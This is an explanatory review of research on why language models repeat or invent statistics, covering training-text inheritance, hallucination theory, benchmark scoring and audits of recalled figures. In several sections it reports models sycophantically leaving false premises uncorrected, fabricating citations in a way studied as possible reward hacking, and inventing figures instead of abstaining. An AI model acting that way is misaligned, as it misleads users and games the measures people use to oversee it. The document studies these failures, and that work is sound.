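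If pretraining works the same way, the World Bank's name helped the 80% claim mainly by leading people to repeat it, and the model then learned from the repetitions. However, all the documents in the experiment supported the same falsehood, so it didn't test whether a model favors a respected source when two sources disagree. Krestnikov cites a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues, *Formality Is Favored*, in which models trained on conflicting texts favored those with a more formal style and higher surface quality. A false statistic in a polished policy report might therefore have an advantage over a correction in a blog post.

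Source labels also matter when a model is given conflicting documents with a question, rather than trained on them. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) compared 15 pairs of source types across 13 models, giving 195 cases. When asked directly which source was more credible, the model stated the same preference it had shown in its behaviour, but more strongly, in 139 cases. In 38 cases it stated the opposite preference, so asking a model which sources it trusts is an unreliable way to find out.

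### A phrase traced into the training text

It is hard to prove that a model got a particular figure from its training text, because a number like 80% appears in many unrelated texts. A meaningless technical phrase is easier to trace. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced "vegetative electron microscopy". No such technique exists; the real method is scanning electron microscopy.

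The phrase seems to have arisen twice. When somebody digitised two journal articles from the 1950s, the software read across a page with two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. The phrase then appeared in English captions and abstracts of Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably through mistranslation, as the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

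Snoswell and colleagues checked how older and newer models continued passages from the original papers. BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) didn't produce the phrase. GPT-3 (2020) produced it consistently, and the error was still present in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 in 2025. Based on public information about the models' training data, the researchers concluded that GPT-3 most likely picked up the phrase from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages.

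The test has two limits. A model that completes a passage from the old papers may never use the phrase when answering an ordinary question about microscopes. GPT-3 may also have differed from GPT-2 partly because it was far larger and could retain more rare text. Inheritance is still the best explanation, because general knowledge about microscopes would not lead a model to this phrase.

By April 2025 Google Scholar listed only 22 papers with the phrase. The proportions may depend on context, which would explain why so few examples can matter. "Scanning electron microscopy" is far more common across the web, but hardly any text continues those particular passages differently. A rare statistic could persist in the same way if almost every page that discusses its subject gives the same number.

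People had chances to stop the phrase from spreading. According to Retraction Watch, a news site that follows withdrawn papers, a Russian chemist publicly questioned it in November 2022. In early 2025 the publisher Elsevier was still defending the phrase, which had appeared in one of its journals in a paper about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier said it was a short way of writing "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

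A keyword filter could easily remove the phrase from future training text, but it would also remove every article that explains the error. Filtering for a figure such as 80% would not work, since most sentences that contain it have nothing to do with biodiversity.

### Why models reject many popular myths

In 2022, Lin and colleagues published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They called the errors that models learn from people "imitative falsehoods." Newer models avoid many of these errors, which seems to conflict with the experiments on repetition.

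In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked four models whether each of 50 statements from a 2009 book of psychological myths was true. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each accepted 8% of them, Llama 3.3 accepted 22%, and GPT-4o accepted 24%. Two samples of people had accepted 63% and 51%.

The researchers expected every statement to be false, so a model that answered "false" to everything would have scored perfectly. Without true statements, the test can't distinguish knowledge of the myths from a general readiness to reject claims that sound like folklore. The gap between models and people is so large that such readiness probably doesn't explain all of it, but it could explain some.

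Models accepted the fewest myths when the user wrote "I'm very sceptical of" before the statement, and the most when the user claimed to believe it. Koopman and Zuccon used a standard search method to find one passage for each myth in a general collection of web text. Adding these passages made the models less sensitive to the user's wording. Llama 4's acceptance rate fell from 8% to zero with the passages, but Gemini's rose from 8% to 10%.

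In a second test, the researchers had models write passages for and against each myth, then supplied these as though a search had found them. Given passages against the myths, three of the models accepted no myths and GPT-4o accepted 8%. Given passages in favour, Llama 3.3 accepted 65%, Gemini 51% and GPT-4o 41%, while Llama 4 accepted only 4%. The models could evidently produce both the myths and their refutations, and whether they accepted a myth often depended on the passage supplied.

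This is what one would expect from the training text. Some web pages claim that people are left-brained or right-brained, but many others explain why that is wrong. The book that supplied the 50 statements debunks each one, and later studies reprint them in lists of myths. A question about whether such a statement is true resembles those lists and fact-checking articles more than it resembles the self-help pages that spread the myth.

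Koopman and Zuccon can't confirm this explanation, because most developers don't disclose their training text. They also suggest that developers' safety measures and selection of good-quality text may have helped. A controlled experiment would require training the same model on different mixtures of claims and refutations. They propose doing this with OLMo 2, whose training data is public.

Many unsourced statistics don't have this protection, because nobody has debunked them. The claim that people use only 10% of their brains has been widely criticized in public, but the 80% biodiversity claim met almost no public criticism for 22 years after it appeared. A model's good record on famous myths is therefore weak evidence that it will be right about obscure figures in policy papers, even if a user asks whether they are true.

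A model may not correct a false statement even when it can identify it as false. In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on myths about the brain and learning, including the 10% claim. When asked directly, the models judged around 80% of the statements correctly, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Excels at Spotting Brain Myths*. In most earlier surveys, teachers accepted 40 to 60% of such myths.

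The models did much worse when the myth was an assumption inside a practical request. One question assumed that students use only 10% of their brains and asked for exercises to unlock the other 90%. In cases like this, the models often gave the requested help without correcting the myth. Asking them to rely on scientific evidence had little effect, but asking them to correct unsupported assumptions helped considerably. Richter and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The wording of the request may also matter in a simpler way, since texts that list brain exercises seldom include a correction of the premise.

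Repeating a claim within a conversation has less consistent effects than repeating it in training. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) showed models statements in a simulated news feed, then asked the models to rate them. Repetition raised Gemma 3's truth ratings and all of Qwen2.5's ratings, including those for interest and importance. GPT-5 nano's truth ratings didn't change, and it showed mild scepticism towards repeated content.

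### What corrections in the training text can do

An author who debunks a figure nearly always has to repeat it. The *Nature* headline that rejected the 80% claim gives a model another example of the number next to the word "biodiversity", along with the words "no basis". Training on such a text could make the model more or less likely to answer 80%, depending on how well it links the rejection to the claim. The evidence on this is indirect.

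Models still handle negated questions poorly. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negated form in 37 to 71% of cases, for example answering "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. This result only covers questions, and models may handle negation better when learning from training text.

Clear labels on false claims in training text do seem to help models reject falsehoods. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, fine-tuned four small open models on a mixture of ordinary questions and 1,611 false claims from fact-checkers. Each claim came with a correction and a statement that it was false. The models then rejected 76% of 200 false claims that were not in the training set, up from 46%. When the training claims were only about health, the models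 rejected 84% of false health claims but 62% of false political ones, so part of what they learned carried over to new subjects.

The study by Raza and colleagues is better evidence for a special training method than for the effect of debunking articles on the web. They put the label and the correction next to the claim every time, whereas on the web a correction may appear several paragraphs after the claim or on a different website. Their main measure covers only false claims. A test of general knowledge showed little loss, but they left it to future work to measure how often the trained models reject true claims.

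Hedged wording can make a model less likely to reject a false claim. In *On Fact and Frequency*, van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) took false statements about the climate that three models had correctly labelled false and reworded them to express uncertainty. The models stopped labelling them false in 25% of cases, and in about half of cases when the rewording used phrases such as "it is believed". The change isn't always a mistake, since it can be true that people believe something false. But writers often introduce unsourced statistics with such phrases, and a reader who wants to know whether the number is right may get an answer about whether people believe it.

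The same models also estimated, on a scale of 1 to 100, how often people make each reworded statement. Statements with higher estimates were less likely to be labeled "false", but the link was weak, particularly in two of the three models. The estimates also may not match how often the statements appear in the models' training text.

Retracted research is closer to a debunked statistic, because a journal has publicly withdrawn a claim that people may still be repeating. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, extracted 61 claims from widely publicised articles that journals later retracted. In September 2024 they asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each claim was true. About two-thirds of the 610 answers were at least partly positive, and only seven called the claim false outright.

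One of the claims the model endorsed was about the earliest known species of cheetah. The only fossil of that species was a forgery, and the journal had retracted the article in 2012. The model's answers consistently cast doubt on only five claims, all on health topics, including three about COVID-19. Those three had attracted much public argument, and OpenAI may have trained the model to answer carefully on them, so either could explain the doubt.

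The timing of the retractions doesn't explain the positive answers, because only three of the 61 came after the model's training data ended. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that the model may fail to connect a retraction notice with the article. News stories about the original finding can also stay online without any notice, so a model can be trained on the claim in its usual context and on the retraction separately. Still, a claim from a retracted article isn't necessarily false, and the study had no comparison group of claims from sound articles. The researchers also tested only a small model from 2024, without web search.

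Researchers do not appear to have published a test of models on a range of unsourced statistics, or a comparison of their answers before and after a debunking. The 80% claim would suit such a comparison because criticism of it was extremely rare until the 2024 article. Researchers could compare models whose training data ended before and after that date, although the newer models would also differ in many other ways. It would be cleaner to take one model with public training data, continue its pretraining on the critical articles, and measure ΔLL between "80%" and "nobody has measured this" at regular intervals. The test would have to include requests that assume the figure without asking about it, because the models in Richter's study most often left a myth uncorrected when a request assumed it.

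## Why a model invents a figure when it has none

Models sometimes produce figures that appear in no training text, which repetition in that text cannot explain. Kalai and colleagues, three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, have a theory that explains why pretraining produces such figures and why later training doesn't remove them all. They first set it out in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published a revised version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues).

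### Writing true answers and recognising them

The proof starts from a simpler task, in which the model only has to judge whether a given answer is valid. Half the answers in this imaginary test are true and come from the same source as the training text. The other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test, because its probabilities can serve as verdicts. If there are |E| possible errors, the model accepts an answer when it gives that answer a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem then states that

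err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of answers it misjudges in the test, and |V| is the number of valid answers. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model writes answers above the threshold and how often those answers occur in the source of the training text.

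The factor of 2 comes from comparing the two ways to fail the test. If the model accepts an error, it writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|. The same error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so its share of the model's writing is at least twice its share of the test. If the model rejects a true answer, it has given that answer too little probability. A model with a small δ still has to write low-probability answers about as often as the source does. True answers account for only a little of that writing, at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

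The bound is tight for a birthday the model has never seen. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong, and the model gives every date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test, so rejecting it makes err_iiv 0.5. Since no date is above the threshold, δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

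A model that answers every such question with "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem, because if the source nearly always states a date, that model has a δ close to 1 and the bound falls below zero. Pretraining pushes models away from always answering this way. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ isn't zero, scaling the probabilities of all the accepted answers up or down would reduce the training penalty. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment will therefore tend towards a small δ. OpenAI's 2023 comparison for GPT-4 fits this account. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence matched its accuracy well, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

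### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues adapt a method of Alan Turing's to estimate how many questions will be like the unseen birthday. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of arbitrary facts, and 300 of them state a fact that appears nowhere else in the text. The singleton rate is then 30%. If someone deleted one statement at random, there would be a 30% chance that the other 999 didn't contain its fact. The next statement from the same source is in nearly the same position, so there is also about a 30% chance that its fact is new to the model.

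If the facts are truly arbitrary, knowing some of them doesn't help a model predict a new one. A calibrated model still states an answer about as often as the text does, and nearly all of its answers to the new questions will be wrong, so its error rate should be about 30%. These errors concern facts that the model never saw. It may remember all 300 facts that it saw once, and their number is used only to estimate how many others are missing.

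The theorem itself is more cautious. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of statements and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. The third term allows for chance, and in a small collection it overwhelms everything else. The table keeps the singleton rate at 30%, with 364 wrong answers to each question and δ at zero.

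| Statements in the training text | Allowance for chance | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.42 | none |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 17.7% |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 28.9% |

The example with 1,000 facts therefore illustrates the idea but does not prove it. At a million statements the result is informative, and a companion result shows that some calibrated method can keep its error rate to 31.2% or less.

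The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of facts. If 300 of 1,000 facts appear once and the other 700 appear ten times each, there are 7,300 statements and the singleton rate is 4.1% rather than 30%. The theorem also assumes that people ask about each fact in proportion to how often the text mentions it, so users who mostly ask about obscure subjects should expect more errors.

Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between singletons, calibration and errors. Everyday experience partly fits too, since models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, and training text mentions every capital many times. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical follow-up, separates two claims that people often treat as one: that a calibrated model must sometimes produce falsehoods, and that it does so at a rate close to the share of facts it hasn't seen.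 The second claim is stronger, and only it would let anyone predict how many figures a model will invent.

### Why statistics are not like birthdays

Unlike people's birthdays, many statistics can be estimated from related ones. Suppose 61.2% of a country's households had internet access in 2017 and 65.0% in 2019, and a model's training data includes both figures but not the one for 2018. If the model answers 63.1%, halfway between them, it may well be within a point of the truth, and a user who compares the answer with the 2017 and 2019 figures will find nothing odd. But the model could give the same answer even if the true figure was 64.8% because a government scheme had connected most of the new households early in 2018.

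Kalai and colleagues' theory sorts answers into right, wrong and "I don't know", and they acknowledge that it ignores the size of an error. If the true figure is 63.4%, the theory treats 63.1% as being as wrong as 12%. A grader who accepts anything within one percentage point would mark 63.1% correct, and the model's error rate would fall although it had learned nothing new. When a model seems to know a statistic, it is probably sometimes interpolating well.

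Patterns among figures also weaken the guarantee. With 364 possible wrong answers, the term 2/|E| is about half a percentage point. If figures from neighbouring years narrow the plausible wrong answers to 20, the term rises to 10 points, and if they narrow them to two, it rises to 100 points and the theorem guarantees nothing. On the other hand, the theory assumes each fact can be written only one way, but a statistic can appear as 63.1%, "about 63%" or "nearly two thirds". Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when a fact has several forms.

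The theory therefore seems to fit isolated figures best, such as the cost of one town's new bridge or the sample size of an obscure survey, and long official series worst. No one appears to have estimated what share of the statistics in a real training collection appear only once, so the theory doesn't yet give an expected error rate for figures.

The theory also assumes that every question has a correct answer, which is a problem for unsourced statistics. Nobody has established how many thoughts people have in a day, for example, so the only valid reply is that the number is unknown. If the training text never mentioned the subject, a model asked for the number would be in much the same position as with the unseen birthday. But many web pages give 60,000, and a model that repeats this figure copies their error. Kalai and colleagues treat such cases separately, as "garbage in, garbage out".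 Their main theorems assume error-free training text, so the theory explains invented figures rather than copied ones.

### Objections to the theory

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that references to books and articles are an awkward case for the singleton argument. A published work usually appears in many places, including its author's CV, publishers' pages and other papers' references, so the singleton rate should be low. Yet models have often made up references. The researchers argue that the singleton rate only sets a minimum for errors, and that a poor model can add its own. For example, an old kind of language model predicted each word from the two before it. Asked to complete "She lost it and was completely out of", it cannot choose reliably between "her mind" and "his mind", because "She" is too far back. If "She" and "He" are equally common, it will get at least half of such sentences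 wrong, however much text it trains on. A neural network is likewise a less reliable store of titles than a database. Models may garble well-documented statistics for the same reason, which would fit the errors that Ravichander and colleagues found on facts in the training text.

This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. An error rate above the singleton rate can always be explained by a poor model, and one below it by a δ that isn't small. The theory is easier to refute in controlled experiments, where researchers can measure both.

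Other critics ask whether the theory is pessimistic enough. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, because there are some functions it cannot learn. Kalai and colleagues respond in their 2025 preprint that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. Anyone could build a system that never states a falsehood by looking up answers to a fixed list of questions, using a calculator for sums and otherwise saying "I don't know", though it would be of little use.

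*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) largely reconciles the two positions. It shows that in some undecidable areas of mathematics, where no program can settle every question, a system that must always give a definite answer will sometimes be wrong. A system that may abstain can avoid error by leaving some questions unanswered. A model asked for a statistic can abstain too. The number of thoughts people have each day is unknown because measurements are lacking, and a model can report this without solving an undecidable problem.

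*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) raises a different objection. It accepts that abstention and better calibration help, but argues that a model that abstains has still failed at the task because its knowledge of the world is incomplete. This objection is fair when the figure exists. Someone who asks for a town's population needs the number, so a search helps them more than an admission of ignorance. But when nobody has measured the quantity, "I don't know" is close to the best possible answer, and saying that nobody knows is better.

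### What right-or-wrong scoring rewards

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but developers have a reason not to take this too far, because most tests score an abstention the same as a wrong answer, at zero. Suppose a model's best guess at a figure has a 10% chance of being right. The expected scores are

guess: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

abstain: 0

Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses earns about 100 points and writes 900 false answers, while one that always abstains earns no points and writes no false answers. Under this scoring, guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Subtracting points for wrong answers could make abstaining the better choice.

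Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests that appear on popular leaderboards or in developers' announcements. Nine of them give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades answers on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an answer that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair answer with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A reply that looks useful but contains an invented figure could therefore score higher than an honest "I don't know".

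They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered the questions once as written and once with instructions to make its best guess every time.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
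| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Judged only by accuracy, o4-mini looks better than GPT-5-mini in the first comparison, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate. It answered an additional 61.7% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed much the same, about 9% of the new guesses were right, close to the 10% in the example above.

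A similar conflict appeared when the researchers added a simple check to four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The reported scores imply that Grok 4's wrong answers fell from about 47% to 15%, but its correct answers also fell, from 49% to 36%. All four models became less accurate by the usual measure, so a developer who selected models on accuracy would have rejected the check each time.

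The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't prove that test scores keep models guessing. In an article for OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues wrote that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" and that their influence comes through the incentives they set. The theorems can't show how strongly developers respond to those incentives. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it abstained often and scored below an older model on accuracy.

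Training for better reasoning can also make models less likely to abstain. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues on 20 sets of questions. Two reasoning models did 24% worse at abstaining, on average, than matched models without the reasoning training, and they also did worse in the subjects that training covered. Some used the extra time to invent context missing from the question. Training that rewards only correct final answers could explain this, but the comparison doesn't separate the reward's effect from other differences between the models.

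### Whether raters prefer exact figures

Developers also train models on people's preferences between answers. They usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer, and then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people comparing answers like exact figures and seldom check them, this training would reward invented ones.

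The evidence for the first half of that idea is indirect. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises earlier findings that reward models favour longer answers and that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. An exact percentage may sound more assertive than "many people", but these studies didn't vary the figures. The experiments on people's trust in precise numbers had mixed results.

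The claim that raters' taste for numbers causes models to invent statistics is still a guess. There seems to be no published test comparing two answers that are identical except that one gives "43%" and the other "a large minority". *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four reward models, all trained on the same open collection of preferences, with pairs of answers that differed in one feature. The reward models chose vague answers, which made broad claims without specifics, considerably more often than people did, so training on such a reward model could instead make an assistant less specific.

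Invented citations are a closer parallel, because they also look exact and take effort to check. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, taken before and after stages of post-training. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse at the goal itself.

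One part of the study changed only the prompt. Adding a request for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but reduced it in the three base models. The two changes differed by 47.8 percentage points. Requesting a longer answer produced less fabrication than requesting citations, by 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 in Naboulsi's preregistered analysis. Most of the effect therefore isn't due to length alone, though its size is uncertain because the two estimates differ.

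Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of the citations, without any information about whether the cited works existed. It chose the post-trained answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A careless rater could plausibly do the same. But fabrication did not rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, as had been predicted, and the main result could also be explained by post-trained models trying to follow the instruction to supply citations. Naboulsi's verdict on whether the reward causes fabrication is "possibly, but not proven", because only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show this. Similarly, a model asked for "a statistic that shows" something may supply one because it is following the instruction.

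### How financial training damaged numerical restraint

A model can learn to invent figures from examples, without any scoring or ratings. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, for work with company reports. They trained one version on 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, such as summaries and lists of risks, and another on those plus 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculations.

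Each version then summarised 240 passages, 160 of them synthetic and 80 from the annual reports that American companies file with regulators. Half the passages contained amounts of money or other absolute quantities. The rest had none, though some gave percentages, so any sum of money in their summaries had to be made up. The software always picked the most probable token, so the figures didn't come from random sampling. An automatic detector checked the summaries for amounts that had a currency sign or code but no support in the passage.

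| Version of the model | Unsupported amounts, passages without quantities | Unsupported amounts, passages with quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8% | 11.7% |
| Financial writing | 96.7% | 69.2% |
| Financial writing, concepts and calculations | 90.0% | 91.7% |

The rates across all passages were 82.5% and 90.8% for the two fine-tuned versions. The abstract gives 98% for the second, which the results don't support. The paper reports 5.4% for the original model, but its counts (15 of 240 summaries) give 6.3%. Most of these 15 were probably false alarms. Fourteen came from real reports that contained figures, and Li and Liu attribute them to the detector flagging amounts that the model had copied correctly.

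One passage, from a chip company's report, said that data-centre revenue had risen 142% but gave no sums of money. The original model repeated the 142%. The version trained on financial writing reported revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13%, operating cash flow of $1,038 million and a fall in operating income, none of which was in the passage.

Invented figures can be consistent from one answer to the next. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the first version's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" in half of the second's, whatever the company. Li and Liu call this template injection. The model had apparently learned that a financial summary contains revenue, growth and cash flow, and it supplied those figures whether or not the passage gave them. The digits may well have come from training examples, but they count as invented because no text gave them as that company's revenue.

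Poor arithmetic doesn't explain why the model invents figures. A version trained only on calculations came within 1% of the right answer on 16 of 50 financial problems, while the original model did so on none. Yet the original was far better at leaving out amounts it didn't have. Li and Liu distinguish numerical competence, the ability to calculate correctly, from numerical discipline, the habit of giving no figure without a basis for one.

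Li and Liu also conclude that the calculation examples made invention worse, but the evidence for this is weaker. The version trained with those examples did worse on passages that contained quantities but slightly better on those that didn't. It had also trained on 3,500 examples rather than 1,000. To separate the effect of the calculation examples from that of the larger training set, they trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone, and its overall rate was 64.6%. But on the synthetic passages this version tended to repeat one sentence until it ran out of space, which left little room for invented amounts, so comparing the two versions makes the calculation examples look more harmful than they were.

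The main comparison is much more reliable. Two people independently checked the outputs for 50 of the passages and agreed closely on which currency amounts were unsupported. The detector missed only about 1% of the cases they agreed on. A thousand examples were enough to remove nearly all of this model's tendency to avoid inventing amounts. Larger models may lose less of that tendency, and examples of summaries that leave out missing amounts might preserve it, but the study tested neither. It does show that right-or-wrong scoring is only one way later training can produce invented figures.

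### Which digits come out

In the arithmetic tests by Shao and colleagues, models favoured small digits, above all when they made mistakes. Their first wrong digits closely followed Benford's law, which gives the probability that a number begins with the digit d as

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

The total for 1, 2 and 3 is 60%.

The bias also affected a task with almost no arithmetic. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 lists of numbers and asked it to double the last number in each. When one list ended in 1.81 and 8.26, the model identified 1.81 as the last number. When another ended in 8.51 and 1.05, it correctly chose 1.05. Across many such lists, it was more accurate with the digits 1 and 2 than with 8 and 9.

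Shao and colleagues traced the preference to the last of the model's layers, the successive steps in which it processes text. Researchers can estimate which token would be most likely if the model stopped at any given layer. When 1, 3 and 6 were equally likely partway through, the probability of 1 rose fastest in later layers. Much of the bias came from a small group of units that respond strongly to particular digits. Switching some of them off reduced the excess of small digits and corrected some wrong answers, which is better evidence of a cause than the matching frequencies alone.

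There seems to be no comparable test for statistics that a model has to recall. The bias toward small first digits would not help much to spot invented statistics, because real figures tend to begin with small digits too.

It is even less clear whether models favour round numbers. People round many of the figures they write, so we would expect models to do the same, but the amounts that recurred in Li and Liu's summaries included $1,011 million, $1,033 million and $1,038 million. Seven of the eight amounts the paper lists begin with 1. This fits a preference for small digits, but the synthetic training examples could equally have produced the pattern.

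## How often models get figures wrong, and how to tell an invented figure from an inherited one

Most tests of models' figures compare each answer with a reference value. This gives an error rate, but it doesn't show whether the model repeated a wrong figure or made one up.

### An audit of 35,880 answers

Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, asked four models for national statistics about technology, such as a country's yearly number of AI patents or the share of its businesses that had suffered a security breach. Hung took about 2,990 reference values from a database that combines 11 international sources. The values covered 18 indicators and six years between 2010 and 2023, and Hung asked each model three differently worded questions about each value.

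The models gave a number within 10% of the reference value in 27.4% of answers and one outside that range in 71.8%. They answered that they didn't know in fewer than 0.1%. The remaining answers were vague descriptions or concerned the wrong country, year or indicator. The share of numbers outside the range was lowest for Mistral Large 3, at 61.2% of answers, and highest for Llama 4 Maverick, at 85.1%.

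Hung labels every number outside the range a "confident fabrication", which is more than the method can show. The rule is based only on the number, so an answer of "roughly 12,000" could count as confident. Many of these answers may not be fabrications either. In Hung's example, a model gives 12,000 as the number of AI publications the United States produced, when the reference value is 15,000. That answer is 20% too low, but the model may well have learned the approximate size from real text. The range is also narrow for percentages. If women make up 20% of a country's computer science graduates, an answer of 23% counts as a fabrication.

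Other answers may come from a different edition of the data. Databases of publications and patents add records late, so successive reports can give different totals for the same year. Hung's questions named the source but not always the edition. One indicator, on mentions of AI in parliamentary proceedings, has "2022 Annual" in its name but appears under 2023 in the study's list, so a model could reasonably have answered for either year. A figure from another edition is inherited, but Hung's method can't distinguish it from an invented one. Some of the answers within 10% could also be lucky guesses. The 71.8% is an error rate at a strict tolerance, and the share of invented figures could be quite different.

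The choice of indicators also affects the results. The models did better on Africa, with 35.1% of answers in range, than on Europe, with 24.4%, although Hung had expected the reverse because rich countries dominate training text. Hung's more convincing explanation is that figures for the computing power used to train AI models exist almost entirely for a few rich countries, and the models got 1.8% right on that group of indicators. They did best on regulation, at 42.2%, where one question was simply whether a country had published an AI strategy. Hung also suggests that a proportional range favours countries with small numbers, but the range is stricter for very small counts, since only an answer of 5 is within 10% of 5.

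The models almost never said "I don't know", which is harder to explain away. The basic question left room to decline, since it asked for "a specific numeric value if the information is available to you". But it still asked for a number, and none of the three wordings encouraged the model to abstain. Wording did affect accuracy, with the share of answers outside the range falling from 75.9% for the direct question to 67.0% when Hung asked how the country compared with its regional average. Hung worked alone and chose models released in 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

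### Exact recall and blended figures in economic data

Economic statistics allow a closer look at what goes wrong, because agencies publish a first estimate and later revise it, and both versions remain on record. For the Federal Reserve working paper *Total Recall?* (2025), Crane, Karra and Soto asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, for quarterly American figures going back to the 1940s. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) in percentage points.

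| Decade | Unemployment rate | Inflation | GDP growth | Growth in industrial production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1980s | 0.12 | 0.91 | 2.36 | 5.25 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

The model recalled unemployment well but missed many of the quarterly swings in GDP and industrial production. It may be less accurate on older figures because less text mentions them, but the economy was also more volatile then, which makes any estimate harder. The researchers' first prompts often produced ranges or no answer, so they instructed the model always to give a single figure. Their results therefore can't show how often it would otherwise have declined to answer.

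Crane and colleagues found signs that the model mixed first estimates of GDP growth with later revisions. For 1980 to 2019, they calculated which weighted average of the two published figures best matched the model's answers:

answer when asked for the revised figure ≈ 0.59 × revised + 0.41 × first estimate

answer when asked for the first estimate ≈ 0.34 × revised + 0.66 × first estimate

Suppose the first estimate for a quarter was 2.0% and the revised figure is 3.0%. The formulas give 2.6% for a question about the revised figure and 2.3% for one about the first estimate, and the agency published neither number.

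However, the formulas describe averages over ten answers and many quarters. A model that gave 3.0% six times and 2.0% four times would also average 2.6% without blending the two, so the averages can't show whether the model invented in-between figures or repeated real ones from the wrong release.

The model also seemed to mix neighbouring quarters. Its GDP series was much smoother than the real one, as if each answer were partly an average of the quarters around it. To test this, Crane and colleagues told the model to ignore everything after the quarter in question. They compared its errors with the surprise in the following quarter, meaning the difference between actual growth and professional forecasts. If the model had ignored the future, its answers should have been unrelated to the surprise. From 1990 on, leaving out 2020, each extra percentage point of surprise growth went with an answer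 0.16 points higher for the quarter before. For 1960 to 1989, the figure was 0.27 points.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on revisions, and the researchers call it preliminary. The effect appeared only when they controlled for current and earlier growth and for the forecast itself. It did not appear in a simpler comparison or in the full period including 2020.

Models have memorised some other economic figures almost perfectly. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested GPT-4o on figures from January 1990 to September 2023, just before its training data ended. Its average error was 0.03 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for first estimates of GDP growth. For the monthly change in payroll employment, the error averaged 66.3% over the whole period but 0.00% over the last nine years, so the model had apparently memorised only the recent figures.

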